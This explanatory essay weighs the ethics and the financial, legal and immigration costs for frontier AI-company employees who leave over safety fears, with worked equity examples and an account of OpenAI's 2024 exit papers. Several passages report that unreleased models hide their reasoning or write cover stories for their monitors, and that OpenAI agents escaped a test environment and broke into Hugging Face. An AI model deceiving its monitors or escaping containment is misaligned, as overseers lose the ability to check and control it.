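# Can AI-company employees reasonably leave over safety concerns?

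## The choice, and what "reasonably" means

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable AI models. Some of their employees believe the technology could cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction, and most of those employees stay. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with such a warning, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), publicly agreed with him and stayed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted Hubinger as putting the chance of that outcome above 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning systems far cleverer than people, though he believed it was trying its best. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior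 employees are generally more worried. Others had left AI companies with similar warnings, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, noted that this time key staff who remained had endorsed the warning.

Critics say the alarm is advertising. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reported the charge that the companies were fear-mongering, or courting investors ahead of their stock-market listings. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls the fears a distraction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. The charge has some merit against executives, and employees who hold shares would also profit from successful hype. But advertising does not easily explain why employees would say publicly that their employer has no plan for controlling its main product. Anthropic's share prospectus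 lists "existential risks to humanity" among its risk factors, but this is weak evidence either way, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

By late November 2026, the worry extended to models already in use inside the companies. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies and reported that many employees no longer thought the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Her sources described models that hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people monitoring it. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Several employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety and no longer understood how severe the risks were. OpenAI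 replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it may hold back "even when it costs us" and cited a recent model whose training it had delayed to allow for more security. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* pointed out that the employees are anonymous and that no executive answered the charge about profits. Some of the sources also work outside the two companies, so it is hard to tell how many employees hold these views.

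"Employee" covers people in different positions. Capabilities researchers make models more able; Coxon, for instance, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Safety researchers try to make models less dangerous by testing them or finding ways to supervise them. Policy staff deal with governments and help write the company's own rules. Product staff turn models into paid products. A pretraining researcher who fears the next model is helping to build it, while a safety tester with the same fear can reason, often correctly, that the model would be worse without her. Employees also differ in what they know, and someone who sells subscriptions may never have used the unreleased models that frighten the researchers.

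Capabilities work and safety work are hard to separate, though. A safety team that makes a model controllable enough to release also helps the company sell it and pay for the next one.

### The race

The usual explanation for why the companies press on is that they are in a race, and each moves faster than it thinks safe because it expects its rivals to do so. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likened this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which two parties each follow their own interest and end up with a result that both dislike.

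Suppose two companies, A and B, can each slow down or speed up. A company gains 3 points if it pulls ahead, loses 3 if it falls behind, and gets 0 if the two stay level. Speeding up also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt both companies, so both lose 2 points for each company that speeds up. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. Each cell lists A's total first.

| | B slows down | B speeds up |
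|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 0, 0 | −5, +1 |
| **A speeds up** | +1, −5 | −4, −4 |

If B slows down, A gets 0 by slowing down and 1 by speeding up. If B speeds up, A gets −5 by slowing down and −4 by speeding up. A does better by speeding up in either case, and so does B. They therefore both speed up and get −4 each, though both would have preferred the 0 they would get if they both slowed down.

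Let *g* be a company's gain in position from speeding up and *r* the harm from the added risk. Speeding up changes the company's total by *g* − *r* whatever the rival does, so the trap exists only while *r* is above zero and below *g*. That assumption is awkward for anyone who takes extinction seriously, because if a company's own haste added much to the chance of killing everybody, including its owners, *r* would exceed *g* and the company ought to slow down alone. The company can avoid that conclusion by counting only its own share of a harm that falls mostly on other people. It can also argue that a less careful rival would do more damage with the lead, which raises *g*, or that its restraint would achieve nothing because a rival would create the danger anyway.

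The belief that a rival would create the danger anyway turns the race into a different game. Suppose the risk takes a total of 5 points from each company whether one or both speed up. A now does better by matching B, scoring 0 rather than −2 if both slow down and −5 rather than −8 if both speed up. Each company would willingly stay slow if it could be sure the other would too, so reliable information about what the rival is doing might be enough. In the original table, even a signed agreement needs policing because each side gains by cheating.

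In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that takes roughly this view of their employers. According to Axios, the signatories accept that competitive pressure stops any one company from slowing down alone, and they ask the US government to back an international framework for slowing down together. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company helped shape the wording, so a signature is weak evidence of dissent.

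Both versions of the game assume two players who move once and cannot see each other's choice. The real race has more competitors, including Chinese ones. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in September, "We can't pause," because China won't. Companies also watch each other and choose again every few months, so one can slow down and see whether the others follow. In one case, described in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI slowed down first. It held back its Astra model because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework, the published policy on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards.

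The table is consistent with that if something had pushed *r* above *g*, as an incident in July plausibly had. OpenAI's own agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A source told Axios that the break-in had started a broader shift in how the companies thought about scaling safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). So the competitive pressure is real, but "we have no choice" overstates it.

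The assumption that matters most to an employee is that a company is a single player. In practice, only its top executives pick a row in the table. In a newspaper column on Coxon's resignation, Sharma and Monalisa observed that every company can think itself responsible while the race remains irresponsible, and the same goes for people inside a company. Even proof that Anthropic has to race wouldn't settle whether a particular engineer has to help.

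### Six options, and how leaving bears on objecting

An employee who has come to think the work dangerous can do more than stay or quit:

- stay and comply, keeping the doubts private;
- change role, for instance from training models to testing them;
- object inside, to managers, executives or the board;
- report outside, to a regulator, a legislator or the public, while still in the job;
- leave quietly;
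- leave and speak, as Coxon did when, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he called on other staff to rethink their work.

People combine these options, and the order matters. Someone who objects first can still resign later, whereas someone who has resigned will no longer be there when the company decides on the next launch. A contract can also rule out leaving and speaking if it includes a non-disparagement clause, which is a promise not to criticise the company even with true facts. Hubinger and Marks took another route, publicly stating their opinion of the risk without resigning.

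The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) supplied the standard terms for the choices people face when an organisation they depend on gets worse. Exit means leaving, and voice means staying and trying to change things. Changing role is a partial exit, and quiet compliance is neither exit nor voice. According to Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, leaving ends the leaver's complicity in what the group does and can also send a signal that makes the group reform.

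Hirschman's more useful claim is that exit and voice affect each other. Easy exit can weaken voice, because the members who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they would have complained most effectively. Parents who move their children to a private school stop fighting to improve the public one. But voice is easy to ignore when exit is impossible, and a manager has more reason to listen to a researcher who could soon join a rival. The threat of exit works only if management believes she would leave and minds losing her. If she has threatened to quit after each of three launches and stayed, management probably no longer believes her.

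Loyalty, in Hirschman's scheme, is the attachment that keeps people from leaving as soon as they otherwise would, which gives voice time to work. Gehlbach argues in *A Formal Model of Exit* that whether loyalty benefits members depends on its form. If it only makes leaving harder, the leadership can concede less and the members are worse off. If it makes speaking up easier, the members may gain. Staff at frontier developers may well have both kinds: a shared mission that makes frank argument easier, and equity (the shares that form part of their pay) that makes leaving expensive. Outsiders see people staying in either case, so low turnover is poor evidence that a company listens to its staff.

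The theory needs one adjustment before it fits employees. Looking back on the book, Hirschman wrote that he had treated exit as generally requiring no sacrifice, loyalty aside, and voice as taking time, effort and perhaps money. That describes a shopper changing brands. For someone whose income, shares and perhaps right of residence depend on one employer, exit can easily be the greater sacrifice. A critical post on an internal channel takes ten minutes, though it may affect the employee's next promotion.

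When Coxon left, Anthropic lost one objector from its technical staff, but two of its safety leads objected in public the same night. This doesn't fit the simple view that resignations weaken dissent within a company. But it is only one case, and Anthropic's leaders already talked freely about the danger. At a company with a more guarded culture, a resignation might not have led anyone else to speak up.

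### Three questions in one word

Asking whether someone can "reasonably" leave combines three questions. The first is whether the employee can bear the effects of leaving on their finances, family, health, immigration status and job prospects. The second is whether staying is permissible, that is, whether the employee can justify continuing the work to the people it puts at risk. The third is whether the employee is morally required to leave.

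An employee who may not stay in their present job does not necessarily have a duty to leave the company. They can sometimes stop doing the objectionable work without quitting. Many people also hold that no one is morally required to make ruinous sacrifices, or at least that failing to make them is excusable. It therefore helps to ask whether the employee may stay in their present job, and separately whether they must leave the company, given what they would lose by leaving.

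Outsiders who judge employees tend to infer whether they should leave from whether they can afford to. Some say "They are rich, so they have no excuse" without showing that the work is wrong. Others say "She has a family to feed," but that alone doesn't show that the work is harmless.

Ruth is an invented employee who tunes the training of a frontier developer's next model. She puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and thinks her work slightly raises it. Her visa depends on the job, she supports both her parents, and her savings would last about three months. The company's model-testing team has a vacancy and would like her to fill it. The example assumes that nobody may knowingly add to a deadly risk for strangers who never agreed to it.

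| Ruth's situation | Can she leave at a bearable cost? | May she stay in her present job? | Must she leave the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | No | No | No, she can transfer |
| She gains permanent residence and ample savings | Yes | No | No, she can transfer |
| As in the row above, but the company refuses the transfer | Yes | No | Yes |
| She has the residence and savings, and already works in testing, where her findings held back a release | Yes | Yes | No |

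The answers about permission depend on the assumed principle. A colleague who thinks someone else would soon be tuning the same model if Ruth left might say that she adds nothing to the risk, and would write "yes" in every row of that column. The testing job doesn't make it permissible to stay indefinitely either. If the company started to ignore her findings, the case for staying would weaken even if her own work stayed the same.

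In the hardest version of the case, Ruth still has the visa, the parents and the three months of savings, but no longer has the option to transfer. On the assumed principle, her work is wrong, and she can stop doing it only by leaving, which would wreck her life. Some people would say that she does wrong but deserves forgiveness. Others would say that no duty can require so much, provided that she objects where she can and starts looking for another job. Both groups assume that leaving would be ruinous, but Ruth has every motive to believe this and may not have calculated whether it is true.

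## Working out what leaving costs

An employee like Ruth can put a figure on much of what she would lose by leaving. The largest loss is usually equity, and its size depends heavily on when she leaves.

### From grant to cash

Frontier developers pay employees a cash salary and much of their remaining compensation in shares. A new employee receives a grant, a promise of a certain number of shares that vest, or become hers, usually in monthly or quarterly steps over four years. Many grants also have a cliff, the first date on which anything vests. If she stays until then, she receives all the shares that have built up since she started, but if she leaves even a day earlier, she gets none. After that, she keeps whatever has vested when she leaves and gives up the rest. This assumes that the company cannot take back vested shares, as OpenAI once threatened to do in its exit papers.

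American start-ups long used a one-year cliff, but competition for staff has shortened it. In December 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the cliff for new employees, after cutting it from twelve months to six that April, and that xAI had made a similar change. OpenAI wanted new staff to take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares vested. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic after four months, said its cliff was six months, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Google DeepMind staff receive shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, which is publicly listed, so they can sell vested shares on most trading days.

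Companies rarely publish individual employees' stock grants. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's stock-based pay at about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, but a few very large packages can raise that average. Anthropic's board approved about 91 million restricted stock units, worth $5.8 billion, after June 2026, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give an employee one share once they meet conditions such as staying until a given date.

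The United States taxes the shares as wages on the day the employee receives them, and a highly paid Californian can lose about half their value to federal and state income tax. At a private company, she would owe that tax on shares she couldn't sell, so many start-ups also require the company to list or find a buyer before employees receive the shares. An employee who leaves before then can often keep the units that have met the time condition, though they may expire first. When the company lists, several years of units can become taxable income at once.

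The tax is based on the share price on the day the employee receives the shares. Suppose a share is taxed as income at $97.17, Anthropic's closing price on its first day of trading, and the employee owes half of that. Two trading days later the share closed at $87.64, so the tax would have been 55% of the share's value.

Options can cost a leaver more. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, and leavers often have only about 90 days to use their vested options before losing them. Someone with 50,000 options at $5 each, when the shares are worth $80, needs $250,000 to buy the shares. Depending on the type of option, she may also immediately owe income tax on a gain of $3.75 million. If the company is private, she may have no way to sell shares to pay the bill. Some companies give leavers several years instead, and that extra time can matter more to an early employee than a year's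 salary.

Before a company goes public, employees usually get cash through a tender offer, an arranged sale of some of their shares to investors. OpenAI's staff sold $6.6 billion of shares this way in October 2025, at a $500 billion valuation. Anthropic held a tender offer in April 2026 at $25.91 a share, and Protos lists its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the sellers. The company decides when to hold a tender offer and who may take part, so someone who leaves can't count on selling in the next one. Selling early can also mean missing out on a higher price. A month after Anthropic's offer, investors paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share.

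### What changed when Anthropic listed

*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November 2026. A listing gives shares a public price, but it usually comes with a lock-up, a period when insiders cannot sell. At Anthropic, the lock-up lasts up to 180 days for most holders, though it could end sooner, after the results for the first quarter of 2027. For the founders, it lasts up to 365 days.

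Employees can sell some shares earlier. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, they could sell 10% on the day of the listing and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, due early in 2027. For an employee with $3.6 million of vested shares at a steady price, that means $360,000 on the first day, $1.26 million after the results and the other $1.98 million only later, all before tax.

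The schedule in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* shows that these early releases cover former employees as well as current ones. A lock-up therefore delays the money whether an employee stays or leaves, so it gives her no reason to stay for shares that have already vested. The shares she loses by leaving are the unvested ones. An employee who says she has to wait for the lock-up may be confusing it with vesting, or may want the time for other reasons.

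After the two early sales, most Anthropic employees may sell only through a trading plan that sets the number of shares, price and date in advance. They can set one up only in a five-day window around quarterly results. Many must then wait 60 days before the first sale, twice the legal minimum. Companies normally reserve such rules for senior managers. Teresa Greenip, a wealth manager who advises Anthropic staff, told Business Insider that the system could let executives discuss sensitive matters more openly with employees.

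That is a fair reason, and a worried employee gains from more openness too. But the rule also keeps her money in the company for months after she learns something alarming. Even without the rule, insider-trading law would stop her from selling shares based on secret information. So when she has to decide whether to speak, she may hold a fortune in shares that could lose value if she does.

The quoted share price is also a poor guide to what she will eventually get. Financial Express calculated from the preliminary prospectus that holders could sell up to 1.6 billion more shares within 76 days of the listing, and billions more during 2027. These are maximums, and many holders won't sell. Still, MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) warned that the extra supply could hold the price down for a year.

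According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), employees other than the founders also receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters but no economic rights. Losing these shares would cost a departing employee no money.

### A worked grant

Suppose a company grants a new employee shares worth $4.8 million, vesting over 48 months with a six-month cliff. If the share price stays constant, she earns $100,000 of shares a month. If she leaves at month 4, she gets none of them and gives up the $600,000 of shares she would have received by staying until month 6.

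Now suppose she stays, and the share price triples by month 12, making each month's shares worth $300,000. If she leaves then, she keeps twelve months' worth, or $3.6 million, and gives up the other thirty-six, or $10.8 million. Anthropic's share price more than tripled from $25.91 in February 2026 to $83 in November.

The second loss is eighteen times the first in dollars. But an extra dollar matters more to someone who has few, and economists often represent this with logarithmic utility. Well-being then rises with the natural logarithm of wealth, so that doubling your money does you the same amount of good whether you start with $100,000 or $10 million. On this assumption, the loss from leaving is

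ln(wealth if she stays ÷ wealth if she leaves).

Suppose she has $100,000 of other savings. At month 4 she compares $700,000 with $100,000, a loss in log wealth of ln 7 = 1.95. At month 12 she compares $14.5 million with $3.7 million, a loss of ln(14.5/3.7) = 1.37. By this measure, giving up $600,000 at month 4 is a bigger sacrifice than giving up $10.8 million at month 12.

The employee at month 12 is only tempted to stay. She would leave with $3.7 million before tax, enough to keep most families for decades, and a critic can reasonably say she could afford to go. The employee at month 4 has a better claim to be constrained, but ln 7 doesn't establish it, because the formula measures how far she falls short of what she might have had. Whether she can bear to leave depends on what she would live on afterwards, and with $100,000 and good job prospects she is far from ruin. Someone with the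 same savings but a sick parent and no other offers may be in real trouble.

The ranking of the two losses is also fragile, as it changes with fairly ordinary assumptions:

| Assumption | Loss from leaving at month 4 | Loss from leaving at month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 of savings, no tax | 1.95 | 1.37 |
| The same, with half of the grant going in tax | 1.39 | 1.35 |
| $500,000 of savings, no tax | 0.79 | 1.29 |
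| $100,000 of savings plus $1 million of expected earnings elsewhere | 0.44 | 1.19 |

Without tax, the two losses are equal when she has about $212,000 in savings. Above that, the later loss is larger. The last row matters most for a researcher other companies want to hire, because the simple calculation leaves out her future wages, which are a kind of wealth.

The employee at month 4 can collect her $600,000 by staying two more months, while the employee at month 12 has to stay three more years for her $10.8 million. For her, one more month adds only ln(4.0/3.7), or 0.08. The financial reason to wait for the next vesting date is therefore strong just before a cliff and weak later.

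Employees who leave early lose much less if there is no cliff. Without it, our employee would leave at month 4 with $400,000 of vested shares and $100,000 of savings. Staying two more months would raise her total from $500,000 to $700,000, so her loss would fall from 1.95 to ln 1.4, or 0.34. OpenAI made this change to compete for staff, but on these numbers it probably did more for a worried new employee's freedom than most promises about openness could.

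A good offer elsewhere may not cover her loss if she leaves at month 12. Suppose a rival offers her a new grant of $4.8 million at current prices, again over four years. It would pay her $3.6 million over the next 36 months, against the $10.8 million she would give up. Most of what she would give up comes from the rise in the share price since she joined. The rise at Anthropic was much larger. Protos gives the price in the March 2025 funding round as the equivalent of $5.61 a share, and shares worth $4.8 million at that price would have been worth about $71 million at the listing.

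Logarithmic utility can fail in other ways. Some needs have thresholds, and an employee who must find $50,000 for a parent's operation cares very little about the difference between $10,000 and $40,000. People also judge losses against what they expected to have, so an employee who has already planned a house around her unvested shares may suffer more than the formula predicts. That explains why leaving feels hard, but it's a weak excuse for staying for someone with $3.7 million. The formula is also wrong for anyone who means to give most of the money away. A charity can usually do about as much good with its second million as with its first, so to such a donor the $10.8 million is worth close to eighteen times as much as the $600,000.

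### Visas, families and non-competes

Ruth's visa would probably become a problem before her three months of savings ran out. People on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, generally have up to 60 days after a job ends to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. A spouse and children who came with her would usually have to leave too. In Britain, sponsored workers typically also get 60 days, starting when the Home Office cuts short their permission to stay.

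The deadline is less harsh for someone who can look for a job before resigning. An H-1B worker can start a new job as soon as the new employer has filed its petition, so the 60 days need not begin. But the employers best able to file quickly are large technology companies, including rival frontier developers, while a small safety charity may never have sponsored anyone.

Permanent residence removes the problem, but an application can take years and may narrow the choice further. Once the final stage of an employment-based application has been pending for 180 days, the applicant can generally change employers if the new job is in the same or a similar occupation. A machine-learning engineer could therefore move to another research group, but would have more difficulty leaving to campaign against AI companies full-time.

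Family obligations affect how long savings last. $100,000 covers ten months for a household that spends $10,000 a month and has no other income, but under seven months at $15,000. A partner's wage can make savings last much longer. American employees tend to get health insurance through their jobs. Federal law generally lets them keep the employer's plan for up to 18 months after leaving, but they may have to pay the whole premium plus a small fee. For a family with a seriously ill child, paying this is still far better than a gap in treatment.

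A non-compete clause bars a departing employee from working for a rival for a set time. California law, which covers much of the workforce at OpenAI and Anthropic, voids these clauses, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. English courts enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. In April 2025, Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind had used six-month clauses for some staff in Britain and clauses of up to a year for senior researchers, who stayed on the payroll while they waited. Google said it used non-competes selectively and that its contracts matched market standards.

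A year-long paid non-compete can be a serious setback for a researcher who leaves over safety and wants to do the same work at a company she trusts more, because a year is a long time in this field. It matters much less to someone who wants to leave frontier development altogether, and it may even give her a year's salary while she decides what to do. She would need to check whether the clause, or her notice period, also bars work for a charity or a government.

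Some of the losses aren't financial. An alignment researcher who leaves loses access to the strongest unreleased models, and can no longer run experiments that depend on them. She may also lose daily contact with the few hundred people who understand her work, some of whom may take her departure as an accusation. The effect on her reputation is hard to predict. Mint reported that Coxon's post drew more than 125 million views, which might attract some employers and frighten others. Most people who resign get far less attention, and leaving probably has little effect on how future employers see them.

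### What the job market offers

Employees weighing these costs are also in unusually high demand. Sam Altman claimed in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He had an interest in making a rival look desperate, and Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that such terms applied to a small number of senior roles. OpenAI still reacted by giving some of its researchers and engineers special bonuses, The Verge reported that August. These ranged from hundreds of thousands of dollars into the millions and were spread over two years, which adds to what an employee would give up by leaving.

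People also move often. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks technology workers, reported in 2025 that 80% of recruits were still at Anthropic after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. The figures predate the steepest rise in Anthropic's share price and don't include reasons for leaving, so we can't tell from them how many people left over safety. But they do show that quitting a frontier developer is common, and that many people do it without obvious damage.

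Most of this demand comes from other companies that build AI. A capabilities researcher who resigns from one developer can probably find highly paid work at another within weeks, but that doesn't help her much if she objects to the race itself. Her relevant alternatives are then jobs at a university, a safety institute, a government body or an ordinary software company, which pay well by most people's standards but far less than she earns now. Many employees could therefore find another job quickly and still lose a lot of income by leaving the field.

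Demand also varies by role. Policy staff, recruiters and office managers at the same companies don't receive the offers that make the news, and a junior employee hired six months ago may have neither savings nor a reputation. An outsider who judges AI-company employees by the pay of the best-known researchers will overestimate how free many of the others are to leave.

### Shares promised to charity

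Some employees plan to give away much of their equity, and Anthropic matches its employees' donations. According to Canelakes, about half of Anthropic's staff take part in the donation programme. The company gives three shares for each share donated by longer-serving employees and one for each share donated by newer staff. Protos reports that the one-for-one rate applies to employees with offer letters dated 17 May 2024 or later, and that the match applies to vested shares. For gifts made in August 2026, Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense and later handed over about 28 million shares. In *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg pointed out that such gifts come at a cost to the company's other shareholders.

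TechCrunch, which Canelakes cites, estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock and that the match would add roughly $53 billion at $95 a share. That is about $2.30 for each dollar pledged. If the company matches every pledge, about two-thirds of the pledged value must come from people on the three-for-one rate.

This gives an altruistic employee an argument for staying that has nothing to do with comfort, and it would be glib to call it a bribe. In the worked grant at month 12, if she would give away half of the $10.8 million she has yet to earn, her donations would come to $5.4 million. Charities would receive $10.8 million with a one-for-one match and $21.6 million with a three-for-one match. At $5,000 for each life saved, which is roughly what the charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated for some of its best options, the smaller sum would save about 2,160 people.

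But the charitable argument for staying depends almost entirely on how her work affects the risk of human extinction. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so if her three further years of work raised the chance of extinction by more than about one in four million, the expected deaths would outnumber the lives saved. Ruth, who thinks her work slightly raises a one-in-ten risk, could hardly be confident that the increase is smaller than one in four million. For an employee whose work lowers the risk, the donations are an additional reason to stay.

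It also applies to less money than people may assume. After she leaves, she can still give away shares that have already vested, though she should check whether the company would still match them. Anthropic has separately put 846.8 million shares into a fund for public benefit, and one resignation wouldn't reduce that. The calculation should include only her unvested shares and any match she would lose.

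Donations also reduce an employee's independence. The charities' money rises and falls with Anthropic's share price, so she wants the company to do well even if she keeps none of the money herself. She may find this interest harder to notice in herself than greed.

The founders' pledges should not reassure anyone about their incentives. All seven have promised to give away 80% of their personal equity, a share the Associated Press valued at $112 billion at the listing price. Canelakes reports that the prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Even if the founders fulfill them completely, they will keep $28 billion at that price, an average of $4 billion each.

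### Whether owning shares bends judgement

Owning shares may change what people believe about the danger, without any deliberate dishonesty. The best evidence for such effects comes from experiments on other topics. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), gave pairs of people the same file from a real traffic-accident lawsuit. One played the injured plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both had to predict what a judge had awarded and try to settle. When they learned their roles before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards. Participants earned extra money for accurate predictions, but plaintiffs still expected larger awards than defendants did.

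The order mattered because volunteers who learned their side first read the evidence with that side in mind. An AI employee is usually in the same position, because she receives her grant when she joins and sees most of the evidence about the company's models later. But the volunteers only played a part for an hour or so, with a few dollars at stake. An engineer with years of experience may resist the bias better than they did, but having millions of dollars, a career and a circle of friends on one side of the question could make it much worse.

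A field experiment also shows that owning even small amounts of financial assets can change people's opinions on a grave subject. In *Valuing Peace* (2019), Jha and Shayo randomly gave some Israelis financial assets, including shares, before the 2015 election and encouraged them to trade. Those who received the assets became 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to vote for parties that favoured a peace settlement. But they may simply have learned more about what conflict does to the economy, in which case the shares improved their judgement. The study therefore doesn't establish whether ownership moves opinions away from the truth.

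Nobody seems to have measured AI employees' risk estimates before and after they receive equity. Their public statements don't fit the simple theory that people with more equity worry less about risk. Hubinger and Marks voiced their alarm while working for Anthropic, and Marks says the senior staff there worry more, even though they presumably tend to own more shares. But seniority also brings knowledge, and companies like Anthropic attract people who were worried before they were rich, so the senior staff might have worried even more without their shares.

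Owning shares may mainly bias a well-paid researcher's belief that her presence makes the technology safer. She can hold that belief while admitting that the technology is terrifying, so she can keep her shares without denying her fears. The belief is also much harder to check than the danger itself. Her shares are therefore little reason to doubt her when she says the danger is real, but a much better reason to ask for evidence when she says the world is better off because she stays.

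Disclosing a financial interest doesn't remove the bias it creates. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people advise others on the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who earned more when the other person guessed too high inflated their advice more when they had to disclose this than when they didn't. People who leave can be biased too, since someone who has given up a fortune will want to believe the sacrifice was necessary. Well before her next large vesting date, an employee who distrusts her own judgement could write down which findings would make her leave and give the note to a friend who owns no shares in the company.

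## Checking what has been signed

An employee who resigns normally keeps her vested shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI's paperwork made this depend on her signing another document, which she might not see until her last week. An employee therefore can't work out what leaving would cost without also reading her contracts.

A new employee almost always signs a confidentiality agreement, a promise not to reveal the company's non-public information. It typically covers model designs, test results and launch plans, and continues after she leaves. She may also agree to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator settles disputes with the company instead of a court. Arbitration doesn't limit what she can say about AI, but the public may never learn what the dispute was about. A non-solicitation clause stops her from recruiting her old colleagues, which could be a problem if she hopes to start a safety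 organisation with them. Some versions also stop her from approaching customers.

When an employee leaves, the company may offer her money in exchange for a general release of claims. By signing it, she gives up the right to sue over things that have already happened, such as a withheld bonus or an unfair dismissal. The same papers may contain a non-disparagement clause, which forbids even true criticism. Some employers put this clause in the contract for new staff instead.

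A departing employee can usually refuse to sign exit papers and lose only what the company offers for her signature, often a few months' pay, but the papers she signed on her first day already bind her. She should also ask for the rules of the share plan, because OpenAI's power over vested shares came partly from the founding documents of a holding company, which few employees would think to read.

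### OpenAI's exit papers

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly in the period around building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He refused to sign the exit papers, though he expected this to cost him nearly $2 million of vested equity, which he estimated was at least 85% of his family's net worth. Refusing kept him free to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from revealing its secrets.

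On the logarithmic measure, losing 85% of one's wealth is a loss of ln(1/0.15), or 1.90, almost as much as the new employee in the worked grant lost by leaving two months before her cliff. Neither figure includes future earnings, and the 1.90 applies only if OpenAI would have carried out the threat. If the chance of that was one in ten, his expected loss was 0.19, but he had no way of knowing how likely it was.

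The public learned of the papers on 17 May 2024, when Vox published its first report. A passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog describes a lifelong ban on criticising OpenAI, under which even admitting the agreement existed was a violation. Sam Altman apologised the next day. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known its papers threatened to do so.

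Vox then obtained hundreds of pages of company documents, which made Altman's account harder to believe. A separation letter signed by Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told departing employees with vested units (OpenAI's form of equity) to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". The holding company's founding documents, which Altman signed on 10 April 2023, contained the same 60-day condition and also let the company reduce to zero the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed. Perhaps he signed without reading them closely, but an employee deciding whether to refuse the release could hardly have relied on that.

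In practice, departing employees often had much less than 60 days. In two cases, the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to find a lawyer, a company representative insisted on the original deadline. Another asked for two more weeks and received an email saying that if he didn't sign, "it could impact your equity". California requires employers to give departing employees at least five business days to consult a lawyer about a separation agreement. Seven days usually include five business days, so the deadline may have been legal, but that is very little time to find a lawyer who understands private-company equity and get an answer.

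One former employee refused to sign the first version and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units but told him he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. He would have kept his units but might have been unable to sell them for years. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", but did not say what happened to people who refused to sign.

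On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees in a memo seen by CNBC that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo's units were therefore safe too. OpenAI also said it would not enforce their non-solicitation and non-disparagement clauses, except for "mutual" non-disparagement clauses, in which it had also promised not to criticise the employee. That exception may be why Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) said the release covered a majority of past employees. In August, Altman wrote that OpenAI had also voided the provisions that let it cancel vested equity.

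Vox reported that most people leaving OpenAI gave in and signed, so the company got their silence without having to carry out its threat to take their vested shares. OpenAI may well be right that it never took anyone's.

A court might well have refused to enforce those promises. A contract generally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI offered only shares that the employee had already earned. The company could have replied that its equity documents had always made the shares conditional on signing a general release. But someone who reads "general release" expects to give up legal claims, and OpenAI's version also required lifelong silence and secrecy about the agreement itself. A departing employee who wanted a judge to settle the question would have had to risk losing her shares.

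### Shares already earned

An employee who leaves ordinarily loses her unvested shares, whether she criticises the company or praises it, because they are pay for work she hasn't done yet. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon lost his Anthropic equity this way. He would have lost just as much if he had left to look after a relative or had stayed silent.

When a company threatens to take away an employee's vested shares if she speaks out, it makes pay for work she has already done conditional on her silence. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), California's Supreme Court let a bank withhold restricted stock from an employee who had resigned before it vested, because he hadn't earned it. That reasoning does little to help a company once the shares have vested, though it isn't settled whether every form of private-company equity counts as wages.

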